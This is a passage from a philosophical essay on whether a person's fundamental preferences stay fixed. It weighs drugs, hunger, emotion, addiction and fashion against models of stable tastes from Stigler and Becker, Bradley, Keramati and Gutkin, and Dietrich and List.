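These requirements solve the problem of the rock, but not that of the drug. In many situations that never arose, the person would have stayed kind without the drug and would be cruel after taking it. The brain therefore seems to meet Chalmers's first requirement for running C, and nothing about C prevents the brain from meeting the second. The brain also ran A until the person took the drug. Both descriptions are true, so a defender of the thesis needs some other reason to say that a person's fundamental preference survives only if A does.

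### Fixing the description in advance

A defender could say beforehand what the program is and what counts as input to it. CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind* points out that matching a physical system to a program always depends on a model of that system, and that this model often stays hidden. Stating the model makes the claim testable. The woman's input might be whatever she reads, sees or hears about the district, and her program might consist of her starting probabilities, her utilities and the rule of maximising expected utility. If she takes a pill, reads a good report and stays away, the claim that she ran this program throughout is false, and her defender may not rescue it by adding the pill to the inputs afterwards.

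Savage discussed a similar attempt to save the theory by reinterpreting behaviour. A pilot risks his life in a stunt for no apparent gain. If he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt serves as advertising, and his behaviour fits the theory. If he needs to prove his courage to himself, it still fits, but less convincingly. Savage thought that some reinterpretations were so strained that they would turn the theory into a tautology, and that there was no firm rule about where to stop. Choosing the description in advance sets a stopping point for a particular claim, but doesn't show which description to choose.

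A pharmacologist might count blood chemistry as an input and so say that the drug left the program unchanged. Someone who counted only written evidence would have to say that a judge whose verdicts change after lunch has a new program. Neither would be wrong about the brain. Fixing the description gives the claim content, but whether a given change counts as overwriting depends on the description. The thesis does require every list of inputs to exclude the utility function, which was included earlier as u. Otherwise no change in what a person fundamentally wants could count as a change in the program.

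Program length could perhaps help us choose between descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an account of computation by Millhouse that favours mappings for which a short program can recover the computational description from the physical one. One could similarly ask how much longer C is than A. If two people take turns in a chair, C is little more than two whole programs and a switch, so it is natural to say that there are two programs. But a drug could turn a kind person into a cruel one by reversing the sign of a single utility. C would then be only slightly longer than A and would still look like a single program.

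### What the input says

The report affects the woman's choice through its content. She would do the same if she heard it over the telephone or read it in French, but she would do something different if the same page had "unsafe" in place of "safe". The drug conveys no information, and it would have the same effect if she took it without knowing.

This seems to require that inputs have meaning, and philosophers disagree about whether computation involves meaning. Jerry Fodor's slogan was that there is "no computation without representation". John Searle, whom Davis quotes, thought that the chess computer Deep Blue worked with symbols that were meaningless to it. If he was right, no computer responds to the meaning of its input as a person does. But one can try the substitutions on a machine without settling that dispute, by presenting the same message in different forms, then different messages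 in the same form, and seeing which changes affect the output.

The letter announcing a death is a harder case. It makes an outgoing person lose their taste for company, and a telephone call with the same news would have had the same effect. The change therefore depends on the letter's content, even though the news gives the person no reason for it. Persistent propaganda can also change what people care about through its content. These cases show that an input can overwrite the program through its content.

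The test must also require, as with derived preferences, that the new choice follow from the old preferences and the new belief. The letter fails this test, but the report on the district passes. Living there is worthwhile whenever the probability of safety is above 0.5, and a good report raises it to 0.8, so the woman's old numbers already implied that she would move in.

The stricter test works well for ordinary evidence because anyone who knows the old numbers can check the derivation. It also makes the thesis falsifiable. If a fixed program is one that changes its choices only through such derivations, the bereaved person is a counterexample, unless their program already had a rule for grief. Hunger is hard to classify because low blood sugar acts on the brain chemically, but the feeling of hunger is also evidence that a person needs to eat.

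### Whether the agent endorses the route

Nesov's picture of a single conditional choice suggests asking whether the agent would have chosen this response to this input. Before reading the report, the woman would gladly commit to living in the district only if the report is good, because that policy is worth 3 to her. Someone who abhors cruelty would not commit to being cruel after taking a drug. They might predict that they would be cruel, but predicting is different from planning. C treats the two alike because it records only what the person would do.

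The agent has to judge the response beforehand, using the utilities it has then. Afterwards, the drugged person may be delighted with the change.

Endorsement can also divide cases that the other tests treat as a single change. Years earlier, the outgoing person might have said that they would want to withdraw for a few months after such a death, but would hate to lose their taste for company permanently. On this test, only the temporary withdrawal belongs to the program they would have chosen. This is more believable than saying that grief either leaves a person's preferences alone or destroys them.

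But approving of a change is different from keeping the same program. A patient may welcome a sedative before an operation, although it acts on the brain chemically and gives the patient no reason to feel calm. A smoker may want a pill that removes the desire for cigarettes. If that desire is one of the smoker's fundamental preferences, the pill overwrites part of the program with the smoker's permission. Conversely, someone might resent a change of mind caused by a salesman who showed them only the facts that suited him, even if they had allowed for this and revised their beliefs correctly.

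Most people have also never considered most of the ways they might change. They can't plan even a picnic for every contingency, so they haven't approved or rejected every possible influence on their character. Their answers on reflection may depend on which argument they heard first, as with the choice between children and charity.

Endorsement is least helpful when a person approves in advance of almost anything. Suppose a convert resolves to value whatever the leader of a sect tells them to value, and ten years later has none of the concerns they had when they joined. Perhaps obedience was their fundamental preference from the start, and their later values all derive from it. Or perhaps they had other fundamental preferences and agreed to let the leader overwrite them. The convert would have endorsed the change in either case, so we cannot use their endorsement to determine which happened.

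## Feelings as something the algorithm reads

Many feelings, like hunger, are hard to classify as either inputs to the decision algorithm or interference with it. The classification depends on what the feeling does in a particular choice, and it can do at least four things.

A feeling can be an outcome that the person values. Someone who wants a pleasant evening may take a hot bath in January and a cold swim in July, because warmth is more pleasant to a person who is cold. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes this effect, known as alliesthesia, and notes that even seawater tastes good to someone who is short of sodium. The bather values pleasure equally in both months but gets it in different ways. Economists explain some acquired tastes similarly.

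A feeling can also be evidence about the world. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a street is dangerous, and knows that she feels afraid on 80 per cent of dangerous streets and 20 per cent of safe ones. If she feels afraid, conditioning on the fear raises the probability of danger to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. If she then remembers that she just drank four cups of coffee, she has another explanation for the fear and should lower the probability again.

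A feeling can also be evidence about what a person values. A teacher who has always meant to become a head teacher may feel only dread when a school offers her the post, and conclude that she wants to teach, not run a school. Her dread would be weaker evidence if she were ill and dreading everything that week. If she had no settled preference to discover, the dread would be helping to create one, so it would not be just evidence.

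Finally, a feeling can be part of the process that picks the act. Suppose a man can settle a dispute with his neighbour and receive £1,000, or go to court, which will get him £400 and cost the neighbour £2,000. He values each option at the money he gets plus w times the neighbour's loss. When he is calm, w is 0 and he settles. When he is angry, w is 0.5, so going to court is worth 400 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,400, and he sues. He may not even expect to enjoy it. His anger gives him no new information about either option and changes only the weight he gives to hurting his neighbour.

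Of these, only a feeling that works as machinery casts doubt on the claim that the algorithm has not changed. The bather, the walker and the teacher choose differently because the same utilities now apply to different facts or beliefs, while the angry man chooses differently because his utilities have changed.

One can tell whether a feeling is evidence or machinery by checking whether it still affects the choice after the person has rejected what it seems to indicate. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, points out that people with phobias usually know the thing they fear is harmless, but that the fear still prevents them from acting on this knowledge. He also cites a patient who, after brain surgery, said she was not hungry and did not want a steak. A few minutes later she pushed other patients away from the lunch table and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Whatever drove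 her to eat was apparently not a feeling of hunger that she could have taken into account.

Loewenstein groups hunger, pain, cravings and emotions as "visceral factors". He accepts that one could formally treat them as inputs into a person's tastes, but thinks this would hide important differences. Hunger makes people worse off even if they consume the same things. It also rises and falls with circumstances and leaves no lasting change in how they are disposed to behave, whereas tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection.

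The same feeling can also play different roles at different strengths. Loewenstein's example is sleepiness. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early, but nobody decides to fall asleep at the wheel. Between these two cases, some people put the alarm clock across the bedroom because they expect to make a bad decision in the morning.

### A rule that takes hunger into account

It is possible to write down a rule that stays fixed while hunger changes what it recommends. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the idea that an animal's body has a set point, an ideal level for each quantity it regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The animal's drive is its distance from that point. In the simplest case, with one quantity at level H and a set point H*:

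D(H) = |H* − H|

If the animal eats something that raises the level by K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the set point is 10 and a snack is worth 3 units.

| Level before eating | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The snack is rewarding at level 4 and punishing at level 10, although the set point and both formulas stay the same. An animal that follows this rule learns nothing new about snacks between the first row and the last, and its goal does not change. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if animals give less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

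Their general version covers several needs at once by raising each distance to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root. With n = 3 and m = 2, a snack that reduces a food deficit from 6 to 3 has a reward of √216 − √27, or about 9.5. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the reward falls to √432 − √243, or about 5.2. Thirst makes food less valuable, just as hunger can reduce an animal's interest in sex.

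This looks similar to the effect of anger on the man with the lawsuit, since in both cases a bodily state changes the weight on something else. One could try to rescue the thesis by making w an input to the man's program, but the triviality objection applies to that move. Keramati and Gutkin's rule is less open to the objection because it fixes in advance how the weights depend on the body, and it could turn out to be wrong. For example, it implies that a large enough meal is worse than nothing for a slightly hungry animal. It also implies that an animal offered both something that brings it closer to the set point and something that takes it further away will take the helpful one first. There is no comparable formula for anger that restricts w.

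The model also helps to separate different reasons for eating too much. At level 9, the snack would take the animal from 1 unit below the set point to 2 units above it, for a reward of −1. The animal might eat it anyway for any of these reasons:

- It mistakes the snack for one worth only 1 unit, and so expects a reward of +1. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin by a mistake in the other direction, since saccharin tastes nourishing but has no calories.
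- The snack is so tasty that it carries a bonus of 2, whatever the animal needs, which makes the total +1. Keramati and Gutkin add such a bonus for foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt, and their simulated animals then settle at a level above the set point.
- The set point has risen to 12, so the reward is +3.

The mistake is a false belief and leaves the rule unchanged. The higher set point overwrites the rule by changing its target. An observer who saw only how eagerly the animal ate could not tell this change from ordinary hunger, because the reward of +3 is the same as at level 4 with the old set point. The bonus is harder to classify. Keramati and Gutkin treat the overeating it causes as irrational, but someone who values delicious food for its own sake would say they were getting what they wanted.

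### Salt, wanting and liking

An animal could follow such a rule in two ways. It could remember that a cue has led to unpleasant experiences and avoid the cue until it leads to a better experience. Or it could remember what the cue leads to and work out each time, from its present state, how good that would be. Only an animal that uses the second method will change its behaviour as soon as its body changes.

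Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats.

1. A metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, and a tube then squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing.
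2. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.
3. One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before.
4. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good.

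The rats went up to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing, so the deficiency had not simply made them more active or more drawn to levers in general. When the researchers later gave them the salt solution again, the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, both signs of pleasure in rats, about forty times as often as before. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less.

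The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and combined this memory with their current need. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, a dose that raises a rat's salt level by 3 units has a value of −3 if the rat is at its set point and +3 if it is 6 units below. The rats' partial return to avoidance also fits a fixed rule, since a similar input produced a similar response. It doesn't prove that the rule was fixed, because a changed rule could also change back, as when a drug that makes someone cruel wears off.

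Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a different formula, in which the pull of a cue depends on its learned value plus the logarithm of a factor κ that reflects the state of the brain. When κ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. In an invented example, the lever's learned value is −2 and κ rises to 20. The sum is then −2 + 3.0, or about +1, so the lever attracts the rat even though the memory of disgust remains.

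The formula measures "wanting", the pull that a cue exerts on attention and behaviour, rather than "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* attributes wanting to large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. In their theory, addiction is essentially an excessive amplification of wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

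In the salt experiment, wanting and liking changed together, and most of the rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever before they tasted the salt. The role of dopamine in salt appetite is less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to Robinson and Berridge's account, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. This result concerns which brain chemicals are responsible and doesn't challenge the observations of how the rats behaved towards the lever.

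The distinction between wanting and liking matters here because neither is the same as preferring. A smoker may want a cigarette, expect little pleasure from it and prefer on reflection not to smoke. If the craving were only evidence that a cigarette would bring relief, it would be an input like any other. But if it makes the smoker light one even when the relief does not outweigh the drawbacks by the smoker's own utilities, it is acting as part of the decision algorithm.

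Robinson and Berridge note, however, that in earlier experiments, rats put into the same new state often failed to perform actions they had learned would produce salt until they had tasted salt in that state. So a rat may be drawn at once to a lever that signals salt but still not work to get the salt. Apparently one part of its brain takes the new need into account immediately, while another relies on old memories of how good the salt was. A single program could contain both parts, but it would not consistently pursue the body's needs.

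### Choosing for a hungrier or fuller self

People have the same difficulty when they choose now for a time when their bodies will be in a different state. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack that they would receive a week later. Half of them chose right after lunch, when most people are full, and half in the late afternoon, when most are hungry. Within each half, some were to receive the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon. The options were apples and bananas, or less healthy snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack in advance:

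| | To eat when hungry | To eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

If everyone had correctly applied one rule to the hunger they would feel on the day, the two figures in each column would be about the same. The employees did take their future hunger into account, since the figures on the left are higher than those on the right. But their hunger at the time of choosing also made a difference, although it would be long gone by the time they ate. (Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, so some of the effect could come from people's habits at different hours.)

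Loewenstein and colleagues explain this without supposing that anyone's utility function changed. They write the utility of consuming c in state s as u(c, s), a single function with the state as one of its inputs. A person now in state s′ who tries to predict it arrives at a mixture of the future utility and the present one:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

When α = 0 the prediction is right, and when α = 1 the person expects to feel as they do now. Loewenstein and colleagues call the error that occurs when α is above 0 projection bias. Suppose someone at level 4 orders the 3-unit snack for a time when they will be at level 10. The snack's utility would be +3 now but will be −3 then. If α is 0.6, they predict a utility of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 3 = +0.6, so they order a snack they will not want.

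The table allows a rough check on the size of the bias, if the people whose hunger was the same on both occasions show what people really prefer in each state. Hungry people choosing for a full self were 16 points above the 26 per cent they should have matched, out of a gap of 52 points. Full people choosing for a hungry self were 22 points short of 78 per cent. The errors are therefore about 30 and 40 per cent of the gap. (These are shares of people and not utilities, so they do not measure α directly.)

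On this account the decision rule stays fixed, because the only error is a false belief about the future. Krügel and Uhl (2021), in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, object that people who correctly predict their later preferences but disagree with them could make the same choices. Their example is someone who can afford either a handmade surfboard or a snowboard. In summer they order the surfboard, which will not be ready for use until the following summer, even though they know that in winter they would have chosen the snowboard. Krügel and Uhl say that no earlier study could rule out such disagreement.

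An experimenter could at least ask people in advance what they expect to want later, and pay them for accurate predictions. If people predicted accurately but still made the same advance choices, that would suggest they disagree with what they will later want. If their predictions leaned towards their present state as much as their choices did, projection bias would be the better explanation.

Misjudged hunger cannot fully explain the employees' choices. When Read and van Leeuwen came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Of the 99 employees who had chosen fruit in advance, about 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Among the 50 who were full on both occasions, 37 had chosen fruit, and about 23 of those 37 changed their minds. These people could tell from their present appetite what they would want later, so Read and van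 Leeuwen suggest that they were imposing self-control on their future selves that they would not impose on their present selves.

One formula can produce this reversal too. Suppose a person counts utility in the present period in full and halves all later utility. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, the healthy option yields 25 in the period when it is received and 200 in the next, and the unhealthy one yields 100 in each. If both are available now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. If both are a period away, the healthy option is worth half of 225, or 112.5, and the unhealthy one half of 200, or 100. The person uses the same formula when they plan to eat fruit and when they later choose chocolate, though they may wish they had a different formula.

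### One rule or two

A fixed rule that covers both hunger and fullness is therefore easy to find, but finding one does not settle whether the hungry person and the full person have the same fundamental preference. It helps to ask whether the person would accept the rule in both states. Almost everyone, hungry or full, would agree to eat when they need food and stop when they do not. The man with the lawsuit, however, has no rule for treating his neighbour that he would accept both when calm and when angry. When calm, he would refuse to plan to sue whenever he is angry, and when angry, he may despise his calm self for wanting to settle.

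Hunger may sometimes be more like anger. Loewenstein expected hunger not to affect choices between money now and money later if the money couldn't be spent on food. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which some participants fasted for ten hours before choosing between smaller amounts now and larger amounts later, such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. It reports that hunger also affected decisions that didn't involve food. If hunger changes how people choose between things they can't eat, it is more than evidence that they need a meal. Few people would endorse that effect on reflection, just as few would endorse judging a thief more harshly before lunch.

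But the person's verdict also depends on their state when they give it. *The Push and Pull of Temptation* reports three studies of people who faced a temptation in either a "cold" state or a "hot" one, such as sexual arousal or a craving. Temptation led people in the cold state to think in ways that supported self-control, but in the hot state the same mental processes supported giving in. So someone who reflects carefully while craving a cigarette may come up with better reasons to smoke it.

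Economists disagree about whether a person's calm verdict is the one that counts. Krügel and Uhl point out that economists usually side with the earlier plan when people want something more merely because it is near, but with the later preference when the cause is a change of bodily state. Yet a bodily state can change only as time passes, so an outsider often can't tell which cause is at work.

Loewenstein describes a study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most changed their minds once they were in labour, and none did so before. Loewenstein thinks the women had not appreciated how bad the pain would be. If so, their earlier choice rested on a false belief, and they knew what they were choosing only once they were in labour. If they had instead judged the pain correctly and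 thought it worth bearing, then the pain overrode a considered preference.

Women who had given birth before changed their minds too. This is some evidence that the change wasn't simply due to not knowing how painful labour would be, although Loewenstein takes it to show how little experience helps people imagine pain they are not feeling. One could ask the women again a few weeks later, when they were calm and had been through labour. Those who were glad of the anaesthesia would probably say they had been wrong beforehand, and those who regretted it would say the pain had overridden their judgement. But by then they might have begun to forget how much it hurt.

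## Explaining changed choices by changed information alone

Women who change their minds about anaesthesia during labour may have wanted the same things all along and only learned how much labour hurts. Stigler and Becker hoped to explain almost every widespread or lasting change in behaviour without a change in taste. They take the proverb in their title, "De gustibus non est disputandum", to mean that there is no point arguing about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. People usually take it to mean that such arguments can't be settled.

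Stigler and Becker thought economists should judge the assumption of stable tastes by how much it helps them explain behaviour, and did not claim to prove it. Economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste have to leave the rest to psychologists, but if they assume stable tastes, they keep looking for a cause. Their claim is weaker than the thesis that a person's fundamental preferences stay the same, since a false assumption can still be useful.

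### Tastes for things people make themselves

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people do not want the goods they buy for their own sake. They use them to produce more basic things, which the theory calls commodities, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ)

Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skill, other inputs)

The function U represents the person's tastes and never changes. The amount of each commodity Z that a person can produce depends on what they buy, how much time they spend and how skilled they are. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", the cost to that person of producing one more unit. Two people with the same tastes may behave differently because one of them can produce a commodity at a lower shadow price.

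The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker explain this by saying that the listener has become better at listening. If an hour of listening costs £20 in lost wages, a beginner who gets 2 units of appreciation from it pays £10 per unit, while an experienced listener who gets 5 units pays £4. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more strawberries when the price falls. The true price is lower still for young people, because each hour also adds to their skill and they have more years left than old people in which to use it.

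Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and each use makes euphoria harder to produce later. A £20 dose might give 10 units at first but only 5 after a year, so the price of a unit doubles from £2 to £4. The user responds by consuming less euphoria. Whether they also use less heroin depends on how strongly they respond to the price.

| | Units per hour or dose | Price of a unit | Units consumed in a week | Hours or doses in a week |
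|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, beginner | 2 | £10 | 10 | 5 |
| Music, experienced | 5 | £4 | 40 | 8 |
| Heroin, at first | 10 | £2 | 100 | 10 |
| Heroin, a year later | 5 | £4 | 80 | 16 |

In this example the user's demand is inelastic, because they give up only a fifth of their euphoria when its price doubles. If they had cut back to 40 units, they would have needed only 8 doses, and nobody would have called them an addict. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas most people would say that addiction makes the demand inelastic. Addiction to music instead requires elastic demand, since listeners spend more hours on it only if they respond strongly to the falling price.

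The theory therefore makes predictions that a bare appeal to changing tastes would not. It implies that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much, while a tax on something like concerts will greatly reduce attendance. Economists can test these predictions by estimating how strongly people respond to prices.

It is harder to say whether the listener's fundamental preference has stayed the same. Nobody can observe a stock of listening skill directly, and an economist who says the listener gained skill may be describing the same change in the brain as one who says the listener gained a taste for music. Calling the change a gain in skill seems more accurate for someone who has become able to follow a fugue than for someone who always heard every note but has only now come to care about the music.

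The theory also has trouble explaining why some addicts want to be rid of their desire. If a heroin user has a fixed taste for euphoria, a cheaper way of producing it would help them most, and Stigler and Becker suggest that a drug like methadone might reduce the harm. A user with that taste would have no reason to pay for a treatment that made them stop caring about euphoria, unless it helped them get more of something else they wanted. Some addicts would accept such a treatment to save their marriage, which fits the theory, but the theory less easily explains those who simply despise the desire.

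### Fashion and advertising

People who liked jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s later stopped liking them, although the jackets looked the same as before. Stigler and Becker's explanation is that the buyers wanted social distinction, and that to get it they had to adopt new styles that other people would soon approve of. They write a person's distinction as the sum of what their surroundings contribute and what they contribute themselves:

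R = D + h

When colleagues buy new clothes, D falls. If it falls from 10 to 6, someone who contributed 5 has to contribute 9 to keep the same distinction, so people may feel forced to follow a fashion they never asked for. The theory also implies that fashions will be strongest in things that others can see and that wear out quickly, so there should be more fashion in furniture than in houses and none in car pistons.

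These are good predictions, and the explanation is probably right for many buyers. But some people find their old jackets ugly in a photograph that nobody else will ever see. The desire for distinction gives them no reason to find the jackets ugly, so either they have picked up a habit of judging clothes as others do, or their taste has changed and they now like the look of the jackets less.

Advertising is the example closest to a pure change of information. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that an advertisement changes how much of a commodity consumers think they will get from a product. Someone who does not know that certain berries contain vitamin C will not eat them to prevent scurvy, but will start to if an advertisement mentions the vitamin. A false belief can have the same effect. In the terms used for the lottery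 ticket, the advertiser has changed only a derived preference.

### Bradley's three models

Stigler and Becker's explanations mix information with skill and with other people's behaviour. Richard Bradley's *Becker's Thesis and Three Models of Preference Change* (2008) distinguishes changes in a person's information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires. In his first model, only the information changes. In the second, the prior beliefs may change too, and in the third, the desires may change as well.

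*The Kinematics of Belief and Desire* (Bradley 2007) gives formulas for these kinds of changes. It uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which every proposition has a desirability, a measure of how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If a proposition could come true in several ways, its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. Below, p and v are the person's old probabilities and desirabilities, q and w are the new ones, and XA means that X and A are both true. T is a proposition the person was already certain of, so hearing it would be no news.

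**Classical conditioning.** The person learns that A is true:

q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(XA) − v(A) + v(T)

The last two terms are the same for every X, so the new ranking is the one the person already had assuming A was true. For example, someone who would take white wine to a dinner with fish and red wine to a dinner with meat will take white after hearing that there will be fish.

**Jeffrey conditioning.** An experience changes the probabilities of several possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, without making the person certain of any:

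q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ v(XAᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k

The constant k keeps the zero point of the scale where it was. It does not affect the ranking.

**Generalised conditioning.** The desirabilities of the possibilities may also change for reasons of their own:

w(X) = Σ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The formula for the probabilities is the same as before. The new part, w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ), is the change in how much the person wants Aᵢ itself. If that change is −k for every possibility, the formula becomes the previous one.

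In Bradley's example, a guest with hay fever would enjoy lunch in the garden only if there were little pollen. Suppose eating outside is worth 10 to the guest when pollen is low and −10 when it is high, eating indoors is worth 0, and where the guest eats has no effect on the pollen. These values leave out constants that do not affect the ranking.

| | P(low pollen) | Outside, low | Outside, high | Average for outside | Preference |
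|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.25 | 10 | −10 | −5 | Indoors |
| Classical: a reliable report of low pollen | 1 | 10 | −10 | +10 | Outside |
| Jeffrey: a half-remembered forecast | 0.8 | 10 | −10 | +6 | Outside |
| Generalised: the guest stops minding hay fever | 0.25 | 10 | 2 | +4 | Outside |

Classical conditioning is right for the lottery ticket and for many ordinary discoveries. It cannot describe the half-remembered forecast, because the guest has not become certain of any proposition A that the rule could use. Frank Ramsey noticed in the 1920s that people can have some ground for a belief merely because they think they remember something. Classical conditioning also cannot lower a probability once it reaches 1. If the guest gives low pollen a probability of 1, the model cannot explain why they move back indoors on hearing that the report was for another town. Jeffrey conditioning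 can be reversed as long as no possibility has a probability of 0.

Bradley gives another case in which it is hard to name the information. He heard that a magpie with young in its nest may attack anyone who disturbs it. This raised his probability that a magpie would attack if it had young, but gave him no reason to think magpies more or less likely to have young. One can describe such a change by dividing the possibilities more finely, into young and an attack, young and no attack, and no young, and redistributing the probability among them.

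All three models require that the person's preferences, assuming a given possibility is true, do not change, a condition Bradley calls rigidity. It can fail when the way a person learns something affects them separately from what they learn. Someone who learns the effects of too much alcohol by drinking it, or discovers a snake in the house by stepping on it, may also change their attitudes in ways that do not follow from the fact they learned. The bereaved person's loss of interest in company is a change of this sort. Generalised conditioning can describe it if one lists the kinds of company among the possibilities and lowers their desirability, provided that the person's preferences given each of these finer possibilities stay the same.

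The formula then shows how the change spreads to other preferences, but not why it began. It also assumes that the person already had attitudes to all the possibilities. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Preference Change*, describe a woman who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She eats a soup that she loves, asks what is in it, and afterwards prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. She had no earlier preference about turmeric that a formula could update. Stigler and Becker would probably say that she always wanted delicious food and has learned how to get it, but then her algorithm must have been able to rank a flavour that she had no way of thinking about.

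Generalised conditioning is the most flexible of the models, so it is the easiest to misuse. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference Change and Conservatism*, criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and says that it neglects an important way that preferences change. Modellers also risk fitting the formula to anything, because it rules out less when they list finer possibilities and adjust the desirability of each more freely. As with the choice of what counts as an input, the modeller has to fix the list before seeing how the person chooses.

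### Which assumptions are ad hoc

Stigler and Becker complained that economists appeal to changing tastes when their analysis has failed. An economist can always suppose that tastes changed to fit the facts, whereas explanations based on changes in prices and incomes have testable implications that can turn out to be false.

Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply that the assumptions needed to keep tastes stable "may well be as ad hoc" as the taste changes they replace. To explain heroin use, for example, Stigler and Becker had to introduce euphoria, a stock that makes euphoria easier to produce, and an inelastic demand for it. Strohmaier and Messerli add that a model with stable tastes cannot be more general than one in which tastes may change, because the second model can also hold tastes fixed and so cover every case the first one covers.

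The dispute has to be settled case by case. An assumption is less ad hoc if it also explains something it was not introduced to explain. The assumption that people want social distinction meets this standard, because it explains both why fashions change and why nobody follows fashions in pistons. If an economist explained a man's new liking for olives by a hidden commodity that only olives can produce, this would explain no more than saying that he has come to like olives.

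Assuming stable tastes can also lead to unusual conclusions. Many economists assume that people care less about a pleasure the further away it is. Such a person seems to want consumption in 1984 more and more as 1984 approaches. Stigler and Becker regarded this as a change in taste and said that their assumption, applied consistently, would rule it out. The employees in Amsterdam who planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate would need another explanation, even though a single formula that discounts the future fits their behaviour.

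### The burden of ever finer alternatives

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whom Strohmaier and Messerli also quote, describe a general method for explaining away changes in fundamental preference. The first step is to describe the alternatives in enough detail to include every difference a person might ever care about. The second is to say that the person's ranking of these detailed alternatives never changed and that they learned something about which one they would get.

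They object that the method unrealistically requires people to have beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of alternatives. To keep the simple assumption that preferences are fixed, the theory has to assume that the preferences themselves are very complicated. If a jacket has 10 features that might matter, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible jackets and 523,776 pairs to compare. With 20 features, there are more than a million possible jackets.

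A defender can answer that a fixed rule need not store its results. Someone who adds up the values of 20 features needs only 20 numbers to rank a million jackets. This answers the objection when features contribute separately, but often they don't. A tie may suit only one of the jackets, for example, and the rule would need extra numbers for such combinations. The person's beliefs would also still have to change by conditioning, which limits how their choices can develop. If an economist keeps adding features to meet those limits, the resulting explanation may be far less believable than a change of taste.

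Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where Do Preferences Come From?*, propose that people's preferences depend on which properties of things currently motivate them. After an attack of gallstones, someone may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring about rich flavours, without having learned anything new about the dishes.

Their model has a fixed "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of properties. In their example, an agent chooses among four cakes, and only sweetness and healthiness can matter. The weighing relation ranks having both first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. The agent judges each cake only by those of its properties that motivate the agent at the time.

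| What motivates the agent | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
| Sweetness alone | The two sweet cakes tie, above the other two |
| Health alone | The two healthy cakes tie, above the other two |
| Neither | All four tie |

An agent who has only sweetness in mind prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that is not sweet. When health also comes to matter to them, they prefer the healthy one. This change can happen without the agent learning anything about either cake, and the weighing relation stays the same. Someone who thinks that a fixed algorithm underlies people's choices can therefore accept the whole model, by treating the weighing relation as the algorithm and whatever the person has in mind as part of its input.

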